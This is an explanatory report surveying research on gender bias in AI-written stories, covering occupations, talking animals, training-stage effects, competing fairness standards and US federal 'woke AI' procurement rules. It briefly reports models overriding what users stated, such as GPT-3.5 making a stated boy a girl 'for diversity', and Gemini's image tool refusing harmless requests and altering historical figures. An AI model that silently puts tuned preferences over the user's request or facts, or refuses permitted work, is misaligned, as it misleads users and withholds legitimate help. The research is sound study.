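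A stronger experiment would edit the gender word and every position after it, at several layers, while the model writes. Researchers could adapt the procedure in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026), which changes the strength of a gender vector in small steps, from −1 to 1, to see how a model's decisions respond. The prompt could ask for a story about "my daughter" each time, and readers could judge whether the girl acts more boldly as the steering gets stronger. They would also have to check that the story still calls her "she", because if the pronoun changed along with the plot, the edit would only have replaced the girl with a boy.

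## What happens when models balance women and men, or avoid gender?

When asked for a story about someone at work, with no gender specified, recent models mostly write about a woman. When the character is a talking animal, they often avoid gender. The stories still aren't even-handed, though both patterns look like corrections of an older male bias. The models still describe women and men differently, and an animal that does get a gender is nearly always male. Several research teams suspect that developers caused these patterns by trying to reduce bias. No developer has confirmed this, and the best evidence, from a model whose training is public, is mixed.

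### Female doctors and male carpenters

Spillner (2024), in *Unexpected Gender Stereotypes in AI-generated Stories*, had GPT-3.5 write roughly 30 stories for each of 66 professions, each describing a day in the life of someone in that profession. An earlier survey had found that people associate half of these professions with women and half with men. In the stories, 66% of the main characters were women, whereas a model that either copied the stereotypes or ignored them would have produced roughly equal numbers of women and men.

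In the stories about doctors, 97% of the main characters were women. Women also dominated among lawyers, astronauts and research scientists, while chefs, pilots and professors were close to evenly split. Carpenters, butchers and computer programmers were still mostly men. The professions that people associate with women did not shift toward men, and in all but five of them every main character was a woman.

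Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025) found much the same pattern in ten newer models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. For *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, they requested 75 story openings for each of 106 occupations. Women were at least 80% of the main characters in 35 occupations, and men in only five. Yet the order of the occupations, from most female to most male, stayed close to the human stereotype. For GPT-4o, the rank correlation with people's ratings (Kendall's tau) was 0.57, which means that the model and the raters put roughly 78% of pairs of occupations in the same order. In all ten models, the order matched people's stereotypes better than it matched the American workforce.

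Mickel, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2025), in *More of the Same*, measured how women and men were portrayed as well as each gender's share of characters. They had GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B write biographies and personas (profiles of an imaginary person) for 63 occupations, using prompts that didn't mention gender. They then used a program that counted pronouns and titles such as "Mrs." to identify each character's gender.

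Women outnumbered men in most occupations and exceeded their share in US labour statistics, even in many jobs that men dominate. The two newer models wrote about women more often than GPT-3.5 did. But the gender split hardly changed among plumbers, carpenters, janitors and technicians, and jobs that women already dominate became even more female. A deliberate attempt to balance the numbers, like the BAME prompts, would have added men to those jobs. Non-binary characters never appeared in the texts by GPT-3.5 or Llama, and GPT-4o-mini included them in only 28 of the 63 occupations.

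### Girls who play football, but no boys who do ballet

Fulgu and Capraro (2024), in *Surprising gender biases in GPT*, found a similar one-way pattern in single sentences. They wrote 20 pairs of sentences in the style of a young child, with spelling mistakes. One sentence in each pair fitted a stereotype of girls and the other a stereotype of boys. They asked GPT models ten times per sentence to imagine the writer's name, age and gender. GPT-3.5 described the writer as a girl all ten times for a sentence about loving football, and nine times for one about loving ballet.

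They scored how far the answers departed from the stereotype, from 0 (never) to 1 (always).

| Model | Sentences that fit girls | Sentences that fit boys |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4 | 0.04 | 0.31 |
| GPT-4o | 0.03 | 0.25 |

In one sentence, its writer, a child, mentions drawing a self-portrait of a boy with blond curls, but GPT-3.5 made the writer a girl nine of ten times. When the researchers asked about the choice, GPT-3.5 correctly identified the stated gender, and in five of the nine cases it gave diversity as a reason for making the writer a girl.

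Fulgu and Capraro infer that post-training has taught the models to include girls in boys' activities but not the reverse. Their score can't distinguish this from a general preference for girls, which would also raise the score for the boys' sentences and lower it for the girls'. Testing sentences without stereotypes would have shown how much of the asymmetry comes from that preference. The models' stated reasons are weak evidence too, since a model can give a plausible explanation for an answer without access to what caused it.

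A second series of tests gave GPT-4 moral dilemmas. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), its average agreement with abusing a man to prevent a nuclear apocalypse was 4.2, compared with 1 for abusing a woman. For torture, the victim's gender made no significant difference. Fulgu and Capraro argue that abuse, unlike torture, is central to public debate about violence against women, so the training must have concentrated on that debate. When they asked GPT-4 to rank the same acts by how wrong they are, it treated women and men alike. Here again, the model's answers to direct questions about gender didn't predict what it did when gender was only a detail.

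### How to compare portrayals when nobody asked for a gender

The audits of bedtime stories could compare daughters with sons because the prompts specified one or the other. The comparison is harder to interpret when the prompt leaves gender out. If biographies of male engineers mention startups more often than those of female engineers, the model may have written "he" first and then mentioned a startup, or it may have mentioned a startup first and then written "he".

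Mickel and colleagues deal with this by also requesting characters of a stated gender, in a method they call GAS(P):

1. Generate biographies and personas without mentioning gender, until there are at least 100 about women and 100 about men for each occupation and prompt.
2. Generate 100 more of each kind with prompts that ask for a woman or a man.
3. In each collection, find the words that are significantly more common for one gender, and drop the pronouns.
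4. Test whether the words that mark women in the first collection resemble those that mark women in the second, and do the same for men.

In the second collection, the gender came before the words, so it must have caused the difference in them. If the same kinds of words separate women from men in the first collection, the model is evidently treating gender the same way even when nobody mentions it.

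The score for step 4 uses word vectors. The distance between two words is 1 minus their cosine similarity, so similar words are close together. For a set of words C and a reference set T,

CH(C, T) = average, over the words in C, of the distance to the nearest word in T

and the score is

score(C) = CH(C, W) − CH(C, M)

where W contains the words that mark women when the prompt asks for a woman, and M contains the words that mark men when it asks for a man. A negative score means that C is closer to the words for women.

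The following example uses words from GPT-4o-mini's texts about engineers, but the distances are invented. W is "awards" and "underserved", and M is "venture" and "opensource".

| Word, with no gender in the prompt | Distance to nearest word in W | Distance to nearest word in M |
|---|---|---|
| empowered (marks women) | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| young (marks women) | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| startup (marks men) | 0.8 | 0.4 |
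| technical (marks men) | 0.8 | 0.6 |

The women's score is (0.5 + 0.7)/2 − (0.8 + 0.9)/2 = −0.25, and the men's is (0.8 + 0.8)/2 − (0.4 + 0.6)/2 = 0.30. If the model portrayed women and men alike, the two scores would be about the same.

### The woman engineer's story is about being a woman

In the real data, the women's and men's scores differed in the stereotyped direction for every occupation and model that Mickel and colleagues could test. They could test fewer than 36 of the 63 occupations, because they needed at least 10% of the texts to be about each gender. The method therefore can't measure bias in the most stereotyped jobs, where the model almost never writes about a man or almost never writes about a woman.

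The researchers grouped the marked words by meaning and looked for groups that recurred across occupations in all three models. Most of these groups marked women, including words around "empathy", "passion", "inspire", "awards", "advocate", "diversity" and "yoga". A group with "sports" and "basketball" marked men. Another group, which contained "woman" and "female", marked women's gender explicitly, and men had no corresponding group.

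GPT-4o-mini's biographies of female software engineers, for example, are largely about being a woman in engineering, while those of men are about engineering itself. Across the prompts with and without a gender, the words that mark women include "barriers", "resilience" and "mentorship", and those that mark men include "code", "projects" and "games".

Mickel and colleagues consider the praise harmful too. They argue that stories of inspiring, prizewinning women attribute success to individual effort and distract from the obstacles institutions put in women's way, and that words such as "advocate" make diversity women's job. Their argument is more debatable than the finding. Winning awards is agentic, so these women don't simply have less agency than the men, and plenty of parents would be happy for a daughter to read about them. Descriptions of appearance aren't limited to women either, since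 Llama's words for male software engineers include "beard", "hoodies" and "sneakers".

The scores moved further apart between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, so the newer model included more women but portrayed women and men in a more gendered way. For software engineers, cooks and chefs, the resemblance to the texts with a stated gender doubled for both women and men. But the evidence for the overall increase is weak, because the p-values were 0.034 for women and 0.037 for men, and neither would remain significant after a standard correction for running two tests. The occupations that qualified also differed between the models, which could explain some of the change.

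The score is also limited because it averages over whatever words mark a gender, so three marked words can produce the same score as 300. If the score did rise, the differences followed the pattern for a stated gender more closely, but the number of differences could have fallen at the same time.

### Talking animals

*Neutrality Bites* is about characters whose gender a writer can easily leave open. Finkley and colleagues had six models continue a line in which an animal announces that it must go somewhere and then arrives. They used seven animals and four places, set a limit of three sentences, and collected 23,800 stories. A program identified which pronouns referred to the animal, and the researchers checked the neutral cases by hand.

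Masculine characters appeared in 40.6% of the stories and feminine ones in 2.2%. In the rest, the models wrote "it" (38.2%) or repeated the animal's name instead of using a pronoun (19%). They hardly ever used "they" for a single animal. The last column of the table is calculated from the published figures.

| Writer | Ungendered | Masculine | Feminine | Masculine for each feminine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
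| OLMo 3 7B | 85.3% | 11.5% | 3.2% | 3.6 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 71.9% | 27.9% | 0.2% | 130 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 9 |
| GPT-4o | 57.0% | 40.2% | 2.8% | 14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.6% | 62.7% | 1.7% | 37 |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.0% | 65.2% | 1.8% | 36 |
| People | 46.7% | 39.9% | 13.4% | 3 |

Cats accounted for over half of the female characters. Eight of 3,400 stories about bears had a female bear. GPT-5.1, the newest OpenAI model in the study, avoided gender much less often than GPT-4o. Its share of male characters was 25 percentage points higher than GPT-4o's, and its share of female characters was one point lower.

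Finkley and colleagues calculate that the models were one-sixth as likely as people to write a feminine character, but they compare model stories set in four places with a survey of people that used only one of them, the river. In the river stories alone, 31.6% of the models' characters were masculine and 2.8% were feminine. On this like-for-like comparison, the models wrote fewer masculine characters than people did and about a fifth as many feminine ones.

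### Does neutrality push female characters out?

Finkley and colleagues conclude that relying on neutral language can make gender bias worse, and the river stories partly support this. The models' share of ungendered characters was about 19 percentage points higher than people's, and more than half of that increase came from having fewer female characters, although people had written only one female character for every three males. If neutral language had replaced male and female characters in proportion, the models would still have written about three males for every female, but they wrote about 11.

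The comparison between models fits less well with the idea that neutral language removes the female characters. If it did, OLMo 3, which avoided gender most, should have had the worst ratio. Instead, its split among the characters who were given a gender was the most even, and close to the human one. GPT-5.1 avoided gender least and had one of the most uneven splits. Only Mistral combined a lot of neutrality with an extreme imbalance. The simpler reading is that these models have a strong male default for animals, which neutral language sometimes hides.

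A child who hears a hundred of GPT-5.1's animal stories will meet about 65 male heroes and two female ones. A hundred of OLMo 3's would have about 12 male heroes, three female ones, and 85 called "it" or "the bear". Children may still imagine those 85 as male, as the people in the survey mostly did when they gave an animal a gender.

### Did developers do this on purpose?

All these research teams suspect that the cause is an effort to reduce bias, or at least some side effect of post-training. For the commercial models, this is a guess based on the models' output. Melanie Walsh, the senior researcher on the animal study, told UW News (*AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories*, 2026) that her team can only probe such models from outside, and she called deliberate neutrality a hypothesis. Mickel and colleagues say they can't confirm the cause because OpenAI hasn't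 disclosed how it trained GPT-4o-mini.

Some circumstantial evidence suggests that post-training caused the shift away from male characters. Older models mostly wrote about men, and the shift is largest for prestigious jobs such as doctor, which critics of AI bias have used as examples for years. Chen and colleagues also compare GPT-4o with GPT-2 XL, which predates modern post-training and made 82% of its main characters men. But the two models also differ in size, age and training text, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of post-training.

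Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) tested the idea directly in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*. They used OLMo 3 7B because its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes the training data and a copy of the model after every training stage. They asked four versions of the model for 9,600 short stories about people in 15 occupations, without specifying gender. The versions came from different points in training: before post-training, after supervised fine-tuning, after DPO, and after reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check.

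Post-training raised the odds of a female character to 2.31 times their original level after fine-tuning, 2.77 times after DPO and 3.14 times after reinforcement learning. The 95% intervals for the three stages overlap heavily (1.72 to 3.11 for fine-tuning and 2.14 to 4.62 for reinforcement learning), so it is unclear whether the later stages added anything to the first. Part of the first increase may also come from the prompts, since the version before post-training needed an opening to continue and the others got an instruction.

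The study also found that, before any post-training, the model already assumed more women than the labour statistics show in nearly all of the 84 occupations in a preliminary check. That lean must come from the original training text or the prompt's wording rather than from post-training. Recent internet text may include many stories written by earlier models, and a new model could learn from them to make doctors women even if its developer didn't intend it.

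A multiplier on the odds also explains how a model can have more women and the same stereotypes. If post-training multiplied the odds by 3.14 in every occupation, the shares would change like this:

| Women before | Women after |
|---|---|
| 1% | 3% |
| 20% | 44% |
| 50% | 76% |
| 90% | 97% |

Gadhia and colleagues' statistical model applies a single multiplier favoring women to all occupations. The occupations keep the same order from most male to most female, jobs in the middle become mostly female, and carpenters remain men, which is close to what Chen and colleagues found. Because the model assumes a uniform multiplier, it doesn't prove that the real one is uniform. But it shows that carpenters can remain men even when the same adjustment applies to every occupation, so male carpenters aren't evidence that developers overlooked that job.

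The researchers didn't find the cause in the fine-tuning data. Female words such as "she" and "mother" were only 7.7% more common than male ones, and most mentions of the 15 occupations referred to men. The data could still be a cause, because the researchers classified the occupations in the users' messages, while the model learns to imitate the answers.

Post-training also changed how much the narratives varied when the prompt stated a gender. Before post-training, narratives about women varied slightly more in content than those about men, by 0.23 standard deviations. After each stage of post-training, narratives about men varied more, by 0.44 to 0.50 standard deviations. Rooein and colleagues similarly found that bedtime stories for daughters were more alike. Gadhia and colleagues found no such reversal after post-training when the model picked the gender itself.

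### How a slight preference becomes 97%

Raters judge one story at a time, so post-training can produce a large majority of female characters without anyone intending it. A slight preference among raters for stories with a female doctor, perhaps because they seem fresher or fairer, is enough to cause this.

The mathematics of reinforcement learning makes this worse. The usual method rewards high scores and penalises moving too far from the original model, and in theory the best compromise is

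π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

where π₀(y) is the original probability of story y, r(y) is its score, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If stories about women score 0.2 higher on average and β is 0.1, the odds of a woman rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4. A model that began with equal numbers would then write about a woman 88% of the time.

This is an illustration, not an account of what happened at OpenAI or Google, but it shows why the results can't reveal whether the cause was an instruction to include more women or a slight preference for heroines. Either would have the same effect on the stories.

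A story can leave an animal ungendered simply because English speakers often call animals "it", or because three sentences are short enough to need no pronoun. People left the animal ungendered in 46.7% of their stories without any safety training, so only the models' additional neutrality needs explaining. An effort to avoid bias is one possible explanation among several. Models may also have learned a formal style in which "it" is the safe choice for a bear.

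### Why a correction for doctors can miss bears

The shift towards women is narrow, and GPT-4o can lean either way depending on what the story is about. It wrote mostly about women when Chen and colleagues gave it an occupation. But when Masoudian and colleagues tested several models, including GPT-4o, with no trait in the prompt, the stories leaned male on average. Among GPT-4o's animal characters, there were 14 males for every female.

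This is possible because a model has no single setting for its characters' gender, and different words determine it in the two kinds of story. A story about a doctor usually introduces a named person in the first sentence, so the gender depends on which first name is likely after "Dr." Training on stories about doctors can make "Sarah" more likely there. In the animal prompt, the bear has already spoken and has no name, so its gender depends on which pronoun ("he", "she" or "it") is likely in a sentence about a bear. Training on examples with doctors may do little to change that.

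What the model learned from books then determines the gender. In 300 popular children's books that Walsh examined with a data journalism site, most of the common animals were usually male, and frogs and wolves were male over 90% of the time, according to UW News. Finkley and colleagues suggest that developers have addressed gender bias in stories about people's jobs, which get a lot of scrutiny, but haven't thought about animals.

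OLMo 3 appears in both studies, so it allows a rough check of whether post-training's shift toward women extended to animals. Suppose that before post-training, the model made animals male three times as often as female, as people do. If post-training had then multiplied the odds of a female animal by 3.14, as it did for human characters at work, about half of the gendered animals would have been female, but only about 22% were. Either the shift didn't extend to animals, or the model started with a much stronger male default than people have.

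No published study appears to have tested which of these is true, although doing so would take little effort. Researchers could give the animal prompt to all four public versions of OLMo 3, then repeat it with "doctor" and "plumber" in place of "bear". If the version before post-training already writes "it" for most animals, then post-training did not introduce that neutrality. If the share of female doctors rises from one stage to the next while the bears stay male, then the correction applies to occupations but does not extend to animals.

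## What would an unbiased story look like?

Any claim that a model writes too many female doctors or too few female bears requires a standard for the right number. At least six standards are in use, and they conflict. Most of them concern who appears in a story, so a model can meet them and still write women as warm and men as the characters who drive the plot. The choice of standard has also become a political dispute in the United States, where the federal government objects to some of the corrections that developers make.

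Telling a model to be unbiased can mean several things. The meanings that GPT-4 gave Dimgba and colleagues included being diverse without stereotypes, being demographically representative and being religiously diverse. The first two can conflict, because a representative cast of carpenters would be almost entirely male and so not diverse in gender.

### Six standards

Matching population figures is the easiest standard to check. If 88% of nurses are women, about 88% of the nurses in stories should be women too. A developer can look the figure up instead of relying on personal opinion, and the stories don't mislead children about the world. But this makes the present imbalance a target for fiction. Women were 3.1% of American carpenters in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' 2025 figures. At that rate, a child who heard 22 stories, each about one carpenter, would have an even chance of never hearing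 about a woman carpenter. The standard also gives no figure for imaginary characters such as wizards, though it does for animals such as bears, about half of which are female.

Equal numbers can also serve as a standard for invented roles, such as wizards. Supporters can argue that fiction need not repeat the inequalities of the labour market, and that neither girls nor boys should be missing from a whole kind of role. Critics can reply that an equal split replaces a fact with a preference. It may also hide real barriers, because a child who reads about as many female carpenters as male ones could conclude that nothing keeps women out of the trade. Mickel and colleagues compared three models against both standards and found that none met either.

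Muthukumarana and colleagues' principle is that changing only the child's gender should not narrow what the stories offer, so nobody has to set a target share. The best argument for it is that the words "my daughter" identify the listener but don't indicate whether she likes astronomy or looking after animals. Its weakness is that a model can satisfy it by giving daughters and sons the same stereotyped stories, with gentle heroines and bold heroes. The principle is also hard to test, because a difference between two sets of stories, even in the stereotyped direction, doesn't prove that one set shows children fewer opportunities. The researchers acknowledge that their word counts can't establish this.

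Deliberate counter-stereotypes go further, with more male nurses and female carpenters than real life has. The experiments with children's books support this approach, since such stories can widen children's ideas about gender, at least briefly. The main objection is that the developer is using bedtime stories to change what children believe, which many parents haven't asked for. Reversals can also become formulaic, with every princess rescuing herself. Recent models seem to apply only half of the idea, because they rarely put men in mostly female jobs. Mickel and colleagues think that showing more women in mostly male jobs can challenge stereotypes, but warn that showing even more women in mostly female jobs may reinforce them.

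A writer can also leave gender open. A nurse called Sam, with no "he" or "she", could be any gender, so the story excludes no child and the developer needn't choose a ratio. But readers supply a gender themselves, as people did with the talking animals, and most would probably picture Sam the nurse as a woman. Long English stories that never use a pronoun for a character are also awkward to write.

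Following the user's wishes is the least controversial standard. A parent who asks for a male nurse, or for a princess who waits in a tower, knows the child better than any developer does. But most people don't specify a gender in their requests, so the model still needs a default. Guessing what the user wants would reproduce the original bias, for example by putting flowers in a story because it is for a daughter.

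### A hundred stories about nurses

Suppose a model writes 100 stories for American families, each about one nurse. Women were 87.8% of registered nurses in 2024, according to Data USA's *Registered nurses*, so a cast that matches that workforce would have about 88 women and 12 men. The share varies slightly by type of nurse, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics lists 89.9% for licensed practical and vocational nurses in 2025.

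To include portrayal, suppose also that the nurse solves the story's main problem in 30% of stories when the nurse is a woman and 60% when the nurse is a man. Somebody else solves it in the rest. Both rates are invented.

| Standard | Cast of 100 nurses | Nurses who solve the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Population figures | 88 women, 12 men | 26 women, 7 men |
| Equal numbers | 50 women, 50 men | 15 women, 30 men |
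| No change with the reader's gender | Any split, if daughters and sons get the same one | Depends on the split |
| Counter-stereotypes | For example, 20 women, 80 men | 6 women, 48 men |
| Gender left open | 100 with no stated gender | No comparison possible |
| User's wishes | As requested, with no answer for other stories | Depends on the requests |

In every mixed cast, a male nurse is twice as likely as a female nurse to solve the problem. Replacing 38 of the women with men doesn't make the remaining women any more likely to solve it. In one respect the change makes matters worse, because the realistic cast had almost four times as many female problem-solvers as male ones, while the equal cast has twice as many male ones as female.

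Portrayal needs a standard of its own, such as

P(solves the problem | female nurse) = P(solves the problem | male nurse)

If both rates were 40%, the realistic cast would have about 35 women and 5 men who solve the problem, and the equal cast would have 20 of each. A developer can combine this rule with any cast that includes both women and men. But someone has to decide which features should be equally common in both groups. Solving the problem is an obvious choice and having a beard is not, but reasonable people will disagree about wearing dresses and crying.

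### One story and the whole collection

A single story may rightly contain a stereotyped character. The story may depend on a mother's self-sacrifice or a knight's vanity, or the writer may be making fun of the stereotype. Banning stereotypes from every story would rule out a good deal of decent fiction, so fairness has to apply to the distribution of stories. Mickel and colleagues take the same view of words such as "advocate", which are not necessarily a problem in one biography but become one when they recur mainly in biographies of women.

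However, no family reads the distribution. Suppose a model matches the population exactly and a child hears five of its stories about nurses. The probability that all five nurses are women is

0.88⁵ ≈ 0.53

so about half of such children would never meet a male nurse. After ten stories, the figure is still 28%. With equal numbers, the chance of five women in a row is only 3%. A model can therefore be perfectly representative across a million users while many of those users see nothing but the stereotype.

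A chatbot that remembers its earlier stories could reduce this problem by working through a fixed mix of characters in random order, so that each family meets a male nurse in about one of every eight stories. It would have to keep a record of what it has told each child, and some parents would dislike a quota in bedtime stories. A simpler approach is to suggest a few quite different plots so that the child, rather than the chatbot, chooses one, though the child may well pick the stereotyped plot.

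### Personalisation and culture

If a parent mentions that a daughter loves ballet, a story about ballet is appropriate. Muthukumarana and colleagues allow this kind of personalisation, but it complicates the audits. If parents of girls mention ballet more often than parents of boys do, the girls' stories will contain more ballet even if the model treats every child alike. Researchers would need to hold the interest fixed and compare "my daughter, who loves maps" with "my son, who loves maps". If the daughter's map leads to a garden and the son's leads to a dragon, the model has added something that neither parent supplied.

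Mickel and colleagues caution that the American statistics they used may not reflect the gender split in other countries. A model could use each country's figures, but it would have to select the right country. The prompts used by Muthukumarana and colleagues give a country of descent, which may not be where the family lives. If a model chose labour figures by ancestry, a girl in Toronto whose grandparents came from a country with few female engineers would see fewer of them in her stories than a neighbour whose grandparents came from a country with more.

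The case for cultural variation is stronger when a family asks for it. Many folk tales have fixed roles for women and men, and someone who requests a traditional tale may want it as their grandparents told it. But a model shouldn't infer from a family's origins that they want traditional roles.

### Non-binary characters

Most of these standards are harder to apply to non-binary characters. The Bureau of Labor Statistics table has a column for women but none for non-binary people, so there is no official share of non-binary nurses to match. Mickel and colleagues use 1.6% of the American population as a benchmark, which would mean one or two of every 100 nurses. Of their three models, only GPT-4o-mini exceeded that share in any occupation, and it did so in 12 of 63.

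If the developer aims for equal numbers and lists three groups instead of two, each group gets a third of the nurses, and the non-binary share is about 20 times the benchmark. But if the stories only matched the benchmark, a child who heard 20 of them would have a 72% chance of never encountering a non-binary character.

It is also difficult to show that a character is non-binary without making the story about that. The program that Mickel and colleagues used counted a character as non-binary only if the text contained a term for a non-binary identity and neutral pronouns outnumbered the others, so it would not count a nurse who is only called "they". A reader could not be sure either, because "they" may only mean that the writer left the gender open. But naming the identity every time is markedness, like "female engineer". A reasonable compromise is to mention it once and continue with the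 plot, as a writer would with a nurse's red hair.

Researchers know little about how models portray non-binary characters. Mickel and colleagues had too few to analyse, and they warn that including more would not guarantee accurate portrayals. Dimgba and colleagues left non-binary characters out because of limited data and methods, and Muthukumarana and colleagues used matched prompts that cover only daughters and sons. A parent can still ask for a non-binary hero, and by the same standard for portrayal, that hero should solve the problem as often as anyone else.

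### Google's historical pictures

The best-known failure of a bias correction involved a tool for making images of people, which Google added to its Gemini chatbot in February 2024 and paused about three weeks later. Mickel and colleagues give the example of a request for a portrait of an American Founding Father, which produced people who looked Black, Asian or Indigenous.

Google's apology, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024), gives two causes for the errors. The company had tuned the tool to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range is clearly wrong. The model had also become overcautious and refused some harmless requests. In a note to staff, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called the offensive and biased responses "completely unacceptable" and promised better testing (Michigan Public, 2024).

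Raghavan still supported the original aim. He wrote that Google's users come from all over the world, and that someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want only one ethnicity. But a request for a particular kind of person, or for people in a historical setting, should get an accurate picture.

The same distinction applies to stories. A story about George Washington has to match the historical record, which doesn't constrain a story about an invented character like Sam the nurse. Historical fiction falls in between, because an invented sailor on a Viking ship can be anyone the period plausibly allows. The Gemini episode is good evidence that a rule about who appears can go badly wrong when a model applies it regardless of context, but it isn't evidence against balancing the cast of a story set in an invented hospital.

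### The American rules on "woke AI"

President Donald Trump used the Gemini pictures as an example in a July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025). The order covers language models that federal agencies buy. Trump describes "diversity, equity, and inclusion" as a threat to reliable AI and says it includes the "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs". He also objects to building concepts such as unconscious bias and "transgenderism" into models.

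The order sets two principles. Under "truth-seeking", models must answer factual questions truthfully and put historical accuracy first. Under "ideological neutrality", developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's output, unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them. The order does not apply to private use, and Trump writes that the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market.

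The case for these rules is that a developer who quietly changes who appears puts its own preferences ahead of the user's request, and sometimes ahead of the facts. A user who sees only one answer can't tell that this has happened. When Dimgba and colleagues prompted Llama 3.1 to explain the cast of its stories about managers, its answer was that it might have underrepresented White characters to correct a historical imbalance. Such explanations are poor evidence of what a model did, but this is the kind of correction Trump has in mind.

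Supporters of correction argue that an uncorrected model isn't neutral either. It has learned from books in which most of the animals are male, and leaving that pattern in place is also a decision about who appears. They can accept that Google's tool was a mistake and still want a model to write more than one kind of nurse. Neither side disputes that a model should write a male nurse when a user asks for one.

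The order doesn't define a neutral cast of characters for fiction. Its first principle hardly applies to a request for a story about a nurse, because the request isn't for facts. A developer who secretly trained a model to make half of the nurses men might well break the second principle. One who disclosed the policy would have a defence, because the order tells officials to accept disclosure of a model's standing instructions, specifications or evaluations. Matching population figures would also take deliberate adjustment, since recent models already overrepresent women among doctors.

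### Where the rules stand in late 2026

In December 2025, the White House budget office issued instructions for carrying out the order. In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, its director, Vought (2025), told agencies to put both principles into new contracts for language models and to update their purchasing policies by 11 March 2026. Agencies should also apply the guidance to image generators where feasible. The guidance lapses after two years unless the budget office extends it. In May, the Department of Energy (2026) issued guidance for its own contracts.

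Parts of Vought's guidance treat bias as a risk to measure and manage, much as researchers do. An agency can ask a vendor for the results of its bias evaluations, including tests with paired prompts on political topics, similar to the matched prompts in the story audits. It can also ask about post-training and about red teaming, in which testers try to provoke biased output. This information matters because the order depends on what a developer intended, which the stories alone can't show. Hickok (2026) criticises the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

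The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, proposed strict terms, then softened them. The law firm Venable (2026) quotes a June draft that barred contractors from intentionally embedding ideological judgements through training data, fine-tuning or standing instructions. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies with major objections to the draft, and its "unbiased AI principles" were one of the points in dispute, as Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*.

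The final version mostly drops that phrase, along with the ban on embedded judgements. According to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factual questions accurately. They must also report, within seven days, any material change that makes the output more biased. The government keeps the right to test models for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and to suspend their use at any time. The clause took effect on 19 October 2026 but is not yet a permanent regulation. In *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the law firm Wiley says it expects a formal rulemaking to follow.

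The Pentagon has kept the original principles. Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that a senior procurement official, John Tenaglia, told the armed services in a memo dated 20 October that compliance with the White House directives is mandatory. He also gave them contract language that they can adapt to each purchase. A company that sells the same model to both the Pentagon and civilian agencies may therefore have to meet two versions of neutrality, and neither specifies how many of the nurses in a story should be men.
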